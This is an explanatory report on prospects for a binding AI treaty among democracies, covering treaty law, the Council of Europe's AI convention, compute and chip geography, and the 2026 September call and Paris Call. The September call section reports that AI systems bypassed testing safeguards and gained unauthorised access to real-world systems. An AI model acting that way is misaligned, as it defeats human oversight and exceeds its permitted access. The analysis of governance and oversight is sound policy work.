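# A binding AI treaty between liberal democracies: whether it can be reached, and what follows if it is not

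## What a binding AI treaty would be and whose signature matters

A binding AI treaty would be a written agreement between states that creates obligations under international law about how they build, control or use artificial intelligence. As of early December 2026, no such treaty between liberal democracies is in force for the most advanced systems. Several democracies want common rules, but the United States, home to most of the leading developers, has kept to voluntary arrangements and supply-chain pacts.

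The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported in late September that the United States saw no need for global controls, and that China did not oppose international oversight within the United Nations. A few days earlier, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that President Trump was rejecting guardrails in public while the two governments held their first dialogue on AI. Domestically, a White House order of June 2026 on the security of frontier models (models at or near the highest level of general capability) relies on voluntary engagement with developers, according to IGCC's *For the future of AI governance, look to Asia*. In November, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the United States would probably oppose even opening talks on a binding treaty about weapons that select and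 engage targets without further human intervention. Campaigners count 130 countries in favour of such a treaty.

### What makes an agreement binding

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for treaties. The United States and India never became parties to it, though both recognise its rules as binding, according to its Wikipedia entry.

Article 2 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states "governed by international law", whatever it is called. A text titled "declaration" could therefore be a treaty if the states meant to take on legal obligations. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands and signed by nine governments, uses the verb "commit" throughout. But nine companies also signed it, and it has no clause on ratification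 or entry into force. A government that ignored it would damage its reputation but would not breach a treaty.

States usually sign a binding treaty before ratifying it, and signing alone usually obliges them to very little. Under Article 12 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can agree that signature is enough to bind them, but large multilateral treaties normally require ratification as well. Until a signatory ratifies, Article 18 requires it to refrain from acts that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty, unless it has made clear that it does not intend to become a party. A short letter can be enough to end this duty, as when the United States wrote to the UN in 2002 to end its duties as a signatory of the International Criminal Court's statute.

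How far Article 18 would apply to AI is debatable. Suppose a treaty capped the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Before the cap took effect, a signatory could wait to hire inspectors without breaching Article 18, but it would find it harder to defend helping a company rush through a training run far above the cap.

Ratification is a state's formal consent, given to other states, to be bound by a treaty. After a state ratifies, the treaty still does not bind it until the treaty enters into force. Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, that happens on the terms the treaty sets, usually a certain number of ratifications. If the treaty sets no terms, it enters into force once every negotiating state has consented to be bound. The Vienna Convention itself dates from May 1969 but did not enter into force until January 1980. The Council of Europe's convention on AI has signatures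 but has not yet entered into force.

Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires the parties to perform it in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from using their domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. A declaration carries no equivalent obligations. But a treaty can be binding without anyone enforcing it. One remedy the Convention provides for a serious breach is to let the other parties suspend or end the treaty, which is a poor remedy if the treaty was meant to prevent something irreversible. An AI treaty would therefore depend heavily on verification, the means by which parties check that others are complying.

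Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, which is why the list of parties matters so much. Even a strict treaty cannot oblige the United States to inspect a data centre in Texas unless the United States joins. Other governments can set conditions for companies that want to sell in their markets, but that is a different and less direct kind of power.

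### Three things a common regime could cover

A common regime is a shared set of rules, standards and checks that several states apply to advanced AI. It need not fit into one treaty, and people who call for a common regime often mean different things.

Some people use "binding AI treaty" to mean one that protects rights when public bodies and companies use AI, for instance to police a city or decide who gets a benefit. The Council of Europe's convention is of this kind. Others mean one that sets safety rules for developing frontier models, mainly to reduce the risk of catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. The leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission sought such rules in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and asked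 UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification.

A third group has in mind joint protection of chips, the machines that make them and the minerals that go into them. The main example is Pax Silica, which the Geneva Graduate Institute describes as a US-led coalition "binding chips, compute and critical minerals". It had seven signatories in December 2025 and 24 by June 2026, according to Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges With Pax Silica* (2026). *Digital Disintegration* calls such groupings "techno-blocs", coalitions that coordinate control over key inputs while excluding others.

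A government that agrees on one of these subjects will not necessarily agree on another. The United States leads Pax Silica, but its government is not listed as a signatory of either the September call or the Paris declaration. India joined Pax Silica in February 2026 but was not among the call's launch signatories.

Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, offers an explanation. She places states on two scales, one running from liberal to illiberal government and the other from corporate interests to social ones. Western Europe and the United States sit close together on the first and well apart on the second. Her remedy is to begin with an agreement on preventing catastrophe alone and to leave constitutional and human rights out of the text, since every state has reason to fear an AI system that escapes control. (She wants China in as well, so this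 is no plan for a club of democracies.)

But safety rules also cost companies money. Bayer concedes that even the minimal aim is in tension with immediate corporate profit, and corporate profit is the scale on which she finds Americans and Europeans furthest apart. Dropping the rights language might therefore remove one transatlantic dispute but not the one over profit.

### Where the developers, the computing power and the chip factories are

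Which signatures matter depends on the treaty's subject. A rights treaty does some good in any country that joins, because it governs how that country's own agencies and firms use AI. A safety treaty for frontier models does little unless it binds the few states where companies train them. Poleg, who charts a database of notable models, found in August 2026 that the United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models. But China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI.

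Computing power, or compute, is also unevenly distributed. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share is rising and was 78 per cent for the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), so the gap is unlikely to close soon.

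Countries other than the United States and China, including Germany, Japan and the Gulf monarchies, hold roughly 18 per cent of the compute. A safety treaty among all the world's democracies except the United States would therefore have less than a fifth of the hardware on its members' soil. If the United States joined, the figure would be at least 72 per cent, even without China.

These are estimates, and China's share varies with the method, though it is far below that of the United States on every measure given here. A simple count of chips puts it at about 18 per cent, but many of China's chips are weaker models. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* puts it at 15 per cent in May 2025, using an older measure, the performance of large computing clusters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which assigns chips by owner rather than location, gives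 just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 were equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, about a third of all China's compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Ownership also matters because a government in Europe or Africa may have a data centre on its territory, and so subject to its law, while the people who decide what runs there work in Seattle. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. American and Chinese firms also operate most of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work; ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts their share at more than 90 per cent worldwide.

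Chip-making gives other democracies something to bargain with. Printing the finest circuits on silicon requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML supplies. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* shows that monopoly and credits the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC with 90 per cent of advanced chips. The dependence on TSMC is even greater for AI, since it fabricates "almost every leading AI chip", according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). TSMC also does the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks this packaging as one of three critical components.

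South Korea's strength is memory, which SK Hynix and Samsung make. Epoch AI forecasts that without foreign memory, the AI compute produced by Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, could be around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028. Japan supplies manufacturing equipment. *AI Chip Supply Chain*, a map of the industry by the campaign group PauseAI, lists Tokyo Electron and Nikon among the makers.

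This position is worth more when chips are scarce. According to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), chip production became a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute in 2026.

 

CNAS, a Washington think tank, concludes that scarcity gives the United States more leverage. It should also give more leverage to the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They would find it harder to use that leverage against the United States, because all four rely on it for their defence and American firms design most of the chips.

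Taiwan also poses a legal problem, because the Vienna Convention covers treaties between states and only about a dozen governments recognise Taiwan as one. It joined the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", and an AI treaty would need a similar arrangement. An agreement on hardware would need transit countries too. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports, a gap that Epoch AI finds consistent with smuggling. Malaysia had not joined Pax Silica by June 2026.

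The middle powers are states, such as Canada, France and Japan, that have influence over AI but are neither the United States nor China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that none of them can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice.

### Who counts as a liberal democracy

V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, sorts countries into four types. It defines a liberal democracy as a country with free and fair multiparty elections, the rule of law, protection of personal liberties, and courts and a legislature that constrain the executive. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that are not free and fair. V-Dem has classified India this way since its 2021 report, and Türkiye for longer. Freedom House, an American non-profit, rates India more favorably, as Partly Free, and rates Türkiye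 Not Free.

So the choice of measure partly decides which countries are invited. Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance* raised this problem in September 2026, in reply to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a global coalition of democracies that would keep critical supply chains among allies. The article grants that his logic is strong, but asks where to draw the line and whether Türkiye and India would be included. A Chinese adaptation, 虎嗅网's *国际AI治理，区域国家集团在中美狭缝之间先达成了共识* (2026), adds a claim that appears to be the adapters' own, that admission becomes a battlefield before the alliance has taken shape.

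Governments have so far avoided this dispute by not applying a democratic test. Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates all endorsed the September call. This may be sensible for safety rules, since a model trained in an autocracy can be just as dangerous as one trained in a democracy. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, governance cannot be limited to one coalition. A democratic test makes more sense for a rights treaty, whose members need to mean roughly the same thing by rights, and perhaps for a chip agreement, whose members must trust one another not to pass chips on or use them for repression.

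The United States is the most awkward case. V-Dem's 2025 report still classed it as a liberal democracy and Freedom House's 2025 edition rated it Free, but both describe 2024, before President Trump's second term began. V-Dem's director, Staffan Lindberg, warned in 2025 that the country might soon lose its standing as a democracy. A treaty that required members to hold such a rating might therefore have to exclude the state that holds most of the world's AI compute.

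## How the Council of Europe's AI convention was negotiated and why it is not in force

The first binding international treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, a body of 46 states founded in 1949 to uphold human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU countries belong to it. The Council's best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, and states on other continents have joined its conventions on cybercrime and data protection. The AI treaty, known for short as the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024, but more than two years later it is still not in force and binds no state.

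In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) reconstructs the negotiation from documents, press reports and seven anonymous interviews from July and August 2025. The interviewees include two members of the negotiating committee's bureau, a European Commission official and a government participant from an unnamed country. Seven interviews are thin evidence of what governments privately wanted, and some points about the United States depend on only one or two of them.

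### From feasibility study to treaty text

In 2019 the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, made AI a priority and set up a preparatory committee. In its feasibility study of December 2020, that committee favoured a new binding treaty over a voluntary instrument or an update of older treaties. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, took over in January 2022 and in June received its mandate to negotiate.

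All 46 member states took part and could vote. The European Commission represented the EU. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists eleven other states that joined as observers: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Argentina, Peru, Uruguay, Australia, Japan, Israel and the Holy See. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry also attended. China, India and Russia were absent.

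The United States had no vote, yet Hoxtell finds that it and the Commission set much of the agenda and shaped the main provisions. In 2022, while the EU was still legislating its own AI Act, Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave them a formal mandate that November. Serious negotiation began only in spring 2023 and ended in March 2024, so governments settled most of the text in about a year. The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

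Governments excluded civil society and industry from the group that did much of the drafting, partly for speed and partly because negotiating positions had leaked. The Commission had first favoured an open process but gave way when the United Kingdom, the United States and some EU states pressed for confidentiality. Campaign groups received drafts but had little time to study them. They often repeated their written comments aloud in plenary to make sure governments acknowledged them.

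Meta, Microsoft, IBM and other companies took part, but private-sector attendance fell considerably after a consolidated draft came out in July 2023. Industry had realised early on that the treaty would set high-level principles for governments to interpret and would place no new direct obligations on firms.

### The bargains over private companies and national security

One of the most contentious questions was whether the treaty should cover private companies. The Commission wanted an "opt-out" model, in which each party would have to apply the treaty to companies unless it chose to exempt itself. This matched the AI Act, which regulates both public and private bodies. The United States wanted an "opt-in" model, in which companies would stay outside the treaty unless a party chose to include them. It said from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only for public bodies and for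 contractors working on their behalf.

Washington's reasons were largely domestic. Congress was still debating whether and how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration had to work with tools such as executive orders, including one on AI that applied mostly to federal agencies. US negotiators did not want to get ahead of domestic policy, but they still wanted a treaty. Hoxtell's interviewees say the administration hoped to agree with other democracies on how governments should use AI, and saw such an agreement as useful in its rivalry with China.

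Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the American position. The Commission resisted, but it had less at stake than it suggested. The AI Act would bind companies operating in the EU whatever the treaty's terms, and EU officials knew that compliance with the Act would satisfy the treaty. The Commission and many EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, also preferred wide participation to a demanding text. The opt-in model prevailed, but the Commission secured one condition, that each party must declare how it will deal with the private sector.

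The two sides swapped roles on national security. The United States wanted the treaty to cover security uses of AI, and the EU wanted them excluded. According to Hoxtell, American officials reasoned that countries with poor human rights records, such as China, could not join if membership meant accepting limits on their security services. They also thought that democracies should not exempt themselves on security grounds. The point about China comes from one interviewee, a civil society representative, so it may be a second-hand account of American motives.

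The EU's refusal to negotiate on national security is easier to document. Its founding treaty leaves national security to each member state, and member governments had insisted on a wide exemption for it in the AI Act. They gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the convention talks. The United States eventually accepted that the Europeans could not change their position.

Each side therefore got its way on the points where its own law or politics left it least room to compromise, and the treaty's firm obligations cover roughly what remained. Bayer describes Americans and Europeans as far apart on corporate interests, which fits the dispute over companies but not the one over national security, where the Europeans asked for the exemption.

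### What parties must do

Article 3(1)(a) of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to apply the treaty to the AI activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf. This covers a police force that buys face-recognition software and a company that uses AI to assess welfare claims under a government contract.

Article 3(1)(b) says each party "shall address risks and impacts" arising from the AI activities of all other private actors, although Hoxtell at times describes the private sector as exempt. A party can either apply the convention's main principles and obligations (Chapters II to VI) to these actors or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can amend the declaration at any time. According to the explanatory report, the measures may be administrative or even voluntary and need not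 involve new legislation, so a government that relied on pledges from its companies could plausibly argue that it was complying.

The exemptions are broad. The convention does not cover national defence at all, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international human rights law and the party's own democratic institutions. The explanatory report interprets this second exemption fairly narrowly, so the convention still covers ordinary policing and any dual-use system that an agency uses for something other than security. But the convention assigns no outside body to check what a government counts as national security.

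The convention also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Campaign groups had wanted firm duties from the earliest stage of research. Government officials feared these would stifle innovation and preferred to focus on how people use AI.

Within those limits, Article 16 requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before a system's first use. Each party must also assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but may decide that none do. Hoxtell counts the requirement for impact assessments among civil society's gains.

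Under Articles 14 and 15, someone who loses a benefit because of an automated assessment should be able to get enough information to contest the decision, and to complain to a competent authority. Parties must also "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. But the duty to provide remedies applies only as far as a party's existing international obligations already require them. According to the explanatory report, the drafters did not intend to create new human rights, only to apply existing ones to AI.

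Most supervision would be domestic. Article 26 requires each party to have an independent mechanism, with adequate powers and resources, to oversee compliance. The parties would also meet in a Conference of the Parties to discuss how to interpret the convention, exchange information and consider amendments. Each party would report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference could make recommendations and help settle disputes amicably, but it would have no power to inspect or punish. A party could leave with a little over three months' notice.

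### How Norway, Ukraine and the EU used the choice

Three signatories had filed declarations about private companies by late October 2026, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. Norway declared on the day it signed that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, without qualification.

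Ukraine, which signed in May 2025, chose "other appropriate measures" and did not name any. If Norway and Ukraine both became parties, the convention's principles would apply to a Norwegian bank that used AI to score borrowers, through whatever rules Norway adopted, while a Ukrainian bank using the same software would be subject to whatever measures Ukraine considered appropriate.

The EU's declaration of May 2026 resembles Norway's but works differently. The EU promises to apply the same chapters, through the AI Act, to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in its territory. An American developer with European customers is therefore covered, but the convention gives it no new obligations because EU governments decided to implement the treaty exclusively through the Act and other EU law. The convention's main legal effect inside the EU may be to make it harder to retreat from the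 Act later, because if the EU repealed large parts of it, it would have to replace them or publicly amend its declaration.

### What the text leaves out about frontier models

The convention does not mention frontier models, the computing power used to train them, or catastrophic risk. Its definition of an AI system, which the drafters took from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is broad enough to include frontier models. A government could also argue that an AI disaster that killed many people would violate the right to life, and that Article 16 therefore requires it to assess that risk.

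The argument is of limited use to a party. Developers make some of the most serious decisions about a frontier model before its release, while they train it and test it for dangerous capabilities, and the research exemption covers most of that period. The convention also sets no threshold above which a model needs special checks, and no common standard for those checks, so two parties could assess the same model, reach opposite conclusions and both comply. The preamble encourages governments to consider wider risks, such as those to health, the environment and employment, but does not oblige them to act on these.

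The explanatory report confines the convention's purpose to the Council of Europe's mandate of human rights, democracy and the rule of law; the negotiators did not set out to write a safety treaty. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so the parties could in principle add a protocol on frontier models. But a protocol negotiated at the Council of Europe would have great difficulty covering military AI, because the organisation's 1949 statute puts national defence outside its remit. The drafters took the convention's defence exemption from that statute.

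### Two ratifications out of five

The convention's 21 signatories are the EU, 15 Council of Europe member states (including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom) and five non-member states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). Under Article 30, the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states.

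The EU was the first to ratify the convention. The European Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). EU governments approved ratification in April, and the Council of Europe (2026) announced it on 15 May. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The Council of Europe's list for November shows no other ratifications.

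Three more ratifications are needed, at least two of them from member states. The fifth ratification starts a three-month wait, and the convention enters into force on the first day of the month after the wait ends. If all three ratifications arrived in December 2026, the wait would end in March 2027 and the convention would take effect on 1 April.

The EU's ratification counts as one of the five the convention needs to enter into force, but not as one of the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which ministers of the 27 EU governments adopted, reasons that the convention overlaps so heavily with EU law that only the Union has the power to join. France, Germany and the other 25 EU countries will therefore not ratify separately.

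Those three ratifications have to come from the 19 member states outside the EU, of which 15 have signed and one has ratified. Hoxtell expected EU members to form the largest bloc of early ratifiers, but the decision has made that forecast out of date.

The decision still leaves the 27 member states a possible route to joining the convention. The EU will ask for 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, and if it does not get them, the Commission should propose that the member states join alongside the Union. But the parties will settle voting rights only after the convention is in force, so member states that join this way cannot help bring it into force.

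The threshold is low enough that Norway, Iceland and Switzerland could meet it between them. Hoxtell thought in late 2025 that the convention would probably reach five ratifications, despite seeing that competitiveness and national security were displacing the enthusiasm for binding rules that existed when the talks began. Slowness alone is weak evidence of failure, since the Council of Europe's data protection convention opened for signature in 1981 and entered into force only in 1985.

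The delay does, however, prevent some states from joining. Under Article 31, a non-member of the Council of Europe that did not take part in the negotiations can join only after the convention enters into force, by invitation, and with the unanimous consent of the existing parties. This is stricter than Hoxtell's description of the convention as open to any state. Brazil and South Korea, which have both shown interest in becoming observers, could not become parties now even if their parliaments agreed.

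### Whether the compromises were worth making

Civil society groups such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch warned during the talks that a treaty without enforceable rights would be little more than a declaration of principles. They argued that most of the danger comes from systems that private companies design and use, where the obligations are loosest. Stoyanova (2025), a legal scholar at Lund University, supports part of this complaint. She reviewed the available negotiating documents and found that the concrete level of protection fell as the talks went on.

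Another criticism, made by Hoxtell, is that the convention's legitimacy suffers because China and India did not take part in the negotiations and few states from the Global South did. This is a serious weakness in a text meant to have global reach. It matters less for a treaty between democracies, although India's absence would be a problem there too.

The convention's defenders argue that a stricter treaty would have had fewer members. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiating committee, argued that the rules had to be binding yet flexible enough for states to fit them to their own legal systems. Hoxtell adds that general principles can outlast a particular technology, and cites the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which is still relevant after more than two decades. Kazakhstan joined that convention in October 2026. The AI convention's flexible text was meant to attract the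 United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, and all four signed.

None of those four has ratified, and the United States, which pressed hardest for concessions, looks least likely to. While the text was still a draft, the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* warned that the concessions on private companies had done little to settle doubts about whether Washington could ratify. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump, who has rescinded the executive order on which the Biden administration's position partly relied. The convention may end up with terms that suit the United States but without the United States as a party.

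A reasonable reply is that Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom shared the American view on private companies, so a stricter text might have lost them as well. The concession also lowered the minimum without preventing anyone from doing more, as Norway's declaration shows. Whether the bargain was justified depends a good deal on whether those three governments ratify. Until at least one does, the critics have the stronger case, because the duties in the text are already weaker and the additional countries have only signed.

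The convention is an encouraging precedent for a treaty on frontier models in one respect, because dozens of governments, including the United States, agreed on a binding text less than two years after the mandate of June 2022. But the compromise that made agreement possible would be hard to repeat. When American negotiators declined to bind companies, the convention still had something to regulate, because governments themselves use AI in policing, welfare and the courts. A frontier safety treaty that left out companies would have very little to regulate, since companies train nearly all frontier models.

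The motives would differ too. Negotiators in 2023 were weighing discrimination, privacy and democratic process. A government that feared losing control of AI altogether might accept terms it refused then. Hoxtell concludes that if like-minded states needed this much compromise, UN efforts involving a wider range of political systems are unlikely to produce meaningful regulation soon. That seems right for human rights, where those systems disagree about the aim itself, but less clearly right for catastrophic risk, which, as Bayer argues, every state has reason to fear.

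## What governments have signed and refused since 2023

Apart from the Council of Europe's convention, nearly everything governments have signed together on advanced AI since 2023 is a non-binding declaration. These declarations are still useful evidence of whether a treaty can be reached, because a government that refuses to sign a non-binding text will not usually accept a binding one on the same subject. However, a government may also refuse because it finds the text too vague, as the United Kingdom did in 2025.

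The most informative texts date from autumn 2026. They are the September call for control of frontier models, the Paris declaration of 9 November on evaluation and incident reporting, and a US-led declaration on supply chains, which ten governments signed in San Francisco on 15 November.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The first AI summit was held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set limits on the risks they would accept and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model that exceeded them. Governments at Seoul agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks in preparation for the next summit.

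That summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no thresholds. About 60 countries signed its declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United Kingdom and the United States refused. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. The United States objected to regulation itself, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", as IAPP's *Deregulation, competition take center stage at AI Action Summit* reports.

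A year later, at the summit in India, the United States signed the New Delhi Declaration, which set no rules for developers. According to MeriTalk, the declaration includes passages on AI's growing demand for energy and on more efficient systems. The Trump administration is therefore willing to sign a multilateral text on AI, at least when it requires little of American companies.

The G7 then discussed AI at Evian, under France's presidency. In July, 170 countries took part in the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), which Finlay wrote with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora.

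Government scientists have cooperated more steadily than political leaders. Several countries set up institutes to test advanced models after the Bletchley summit, and in November 2024 these formed an international network, with the United States among the founders. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It develops and compares methods for testing models but has no power over the companies that build them.

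### The call for control of frontier models

Norway and Finland began the September call. The version that the President of Finland published on 21 September has 22 signatures: two from Finland's president and prime minister, 19 from leaders or foreign ministers of other states, and one from Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The signatories cited recent cases in which AI systems had bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The call remained open for other leaders to endorse, so more may have signed since.

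The signatories mainly "call for" action, most of it by others. They want companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", but only governments can make testing mandatory for every company, and none of the signatories promised to do so.

The milder request to governments is to "further develop and coordinate common standards", share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

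The boldest proposal is only that UN members should "explore creating" a new global body. It could write standards, make verification possible and call governments together once a model's capabilities pass an agreed threshold. Such an institution would go well beyond the Council of Europe's convention, which has no thresholds and no inspectors. Governments would also need to finish the work on thresholds that they took up in Seoul.

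The Council of Europe needed about three years of preparation before its negotiators had a mandate. The September call has not started that kind of work, since it creates no committee and sets no deadline, and it does not contain the word "treaty". It does show that 20 governments, most of them democracies, are willing to say publicly that an international body with a role in verification is worth considering.

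### The Security Council, the Shenzhen summit and Carney's proposal

Two days after the call appeared, the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. The Council can impose legal obligations on every UN member without waiting for any of them to ratify a treaty. But the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each veto a resolution, so this route is available only if Washington and Beijing both accept it.

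There is little sign that they do. On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration, reproduced in People's Daily Online's *Full text* (2026). Its four points cover UN reform, fuel supplies, the limits of international courts and the risk of nuclear war. The presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention AI, even though American and Chinese officials had begun talking about AI by September. The meeting was an obvious occasion to announce any progress, though the declaration was only four short paragraphs long and the talks may be continuing in private.

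Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has proposed a different kind of institution, an international body for technology stability. The idea invites comparison with the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 countries created that board after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate their regulators. Its standards have no legal force, and members rely on peer review and reputation to keep one another in line. (It already takes an interest in AI. Finlay reports that its current chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers in the late summer about the financial system's dependence on a handful of models and cloud providers.)

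A technology body modeled on the Financial Stability Board could start work without any country ratifying it, which would be a great advantage over a treaty. But the Financial Stability Board matters largely because its members include the United States, which has the world's biggest financial markets. A technology board would be much weaker without the United States, which holds most of the world's AI compute.

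### What the Paris signatories promised

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris meeting at his official residence on 9 November. About 50 people joined by video, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. The French presidency published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), though the Dutch government calls it a declaration.

News reports and official lists differ on who signed the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's list has nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting Sakana AI. That list went online about nine hours before the news story, so the reporter probably worked from an earlier version. The official list is the better guide. The difference matters because without Japan and the United Kingdom,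 the Paris Call would look like a project of France, Canada and a few smaller states.

The signatories went further than those of the September call by making promises about their own conduct. They "commit" to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is to cover loss of control and dangerous misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also "agree to publish" the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a shared public repository. Governments commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

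Developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". The Council of Europe's convention largely exempts these stages as research.

The language is weaker on other subjects. Governments only "recognize the need" for legal frameworks that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. On incidents, the signatories recognize the value of stronger reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Developers of frontier models merely "acknowledge" the risk that someone will remove or bypass a model's safeguards, and the importance of addressing it without losing the benefits of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

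The declaration's firmest promise is "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards". But "competent national authorities" establish or recognise those standards, so the promise is only as demanding as each country's own rules. A French company must comply with the EU's AI Act. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which all signed, the relevant national authority is in Washington, where the White House relies on voluntary engagement and an accord with companies. The promise will add little there until federal authorities set binding standards.

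### Whether the Paris Call lacks teeth

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised the declaration as too weak as soon as it came out. Stanciuc points out that it lacks shared risk limits. CeSIA had helped organise a 2025 campaign for international "red lines", meaning things that no developer may build or do, so it was judging the declaration by a fairly demanding standard.

The text supports the complaint, because it doesn't define an unacceptable result. Under the Paris framework, an evaluator could find that a model gives substantial help to someone making a biological weapon and publish the non-sensitive part of that finding, and the developer would still be free to release the model. The companies' Seoul commitments of 2024 were stricter on this point, since each company promised to set its own limit and to stop if it could not stay below that limit. The Paris signatories also call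 verification urgent but provide no way for one state to check on another. They set no dates and did not arrange to report on progress, which parties to the Council of Europe's convention would have to do.

The case for starting this way is that governments can do it soon. According to Macron, the meeting agreed to prioritize independent and public evaluation, faster sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. Finlay had made a similar argument about the UN in September, before the Paris text existed. She wants independent testing against agreed thresholds and published safety protocols, but proposes that governments begin with "no regret" steps, such as a common safety baseline drawn from existing standards, including the OECD's AI principles, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct and the Seoul commitments. She also suggests that a few countries test products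 together under each other's rules, as financial regulators already do.

A treaty that forbids models above some level of danger needs a way to measure danger that all its parties trust. If British and Japanese evaluators test the same model and get different answers, the parties cannot enforce a limit, however strict its wording. Shared evaluation would help them agree on measurements, and a record of real incidents would help them decide where to set the limits. The network of testing institutes, which the Paris signatories name for this purpose, could do some of the work. Because the United States helped to found the network, American scientists could contribute to common methods even though their government did not sign.

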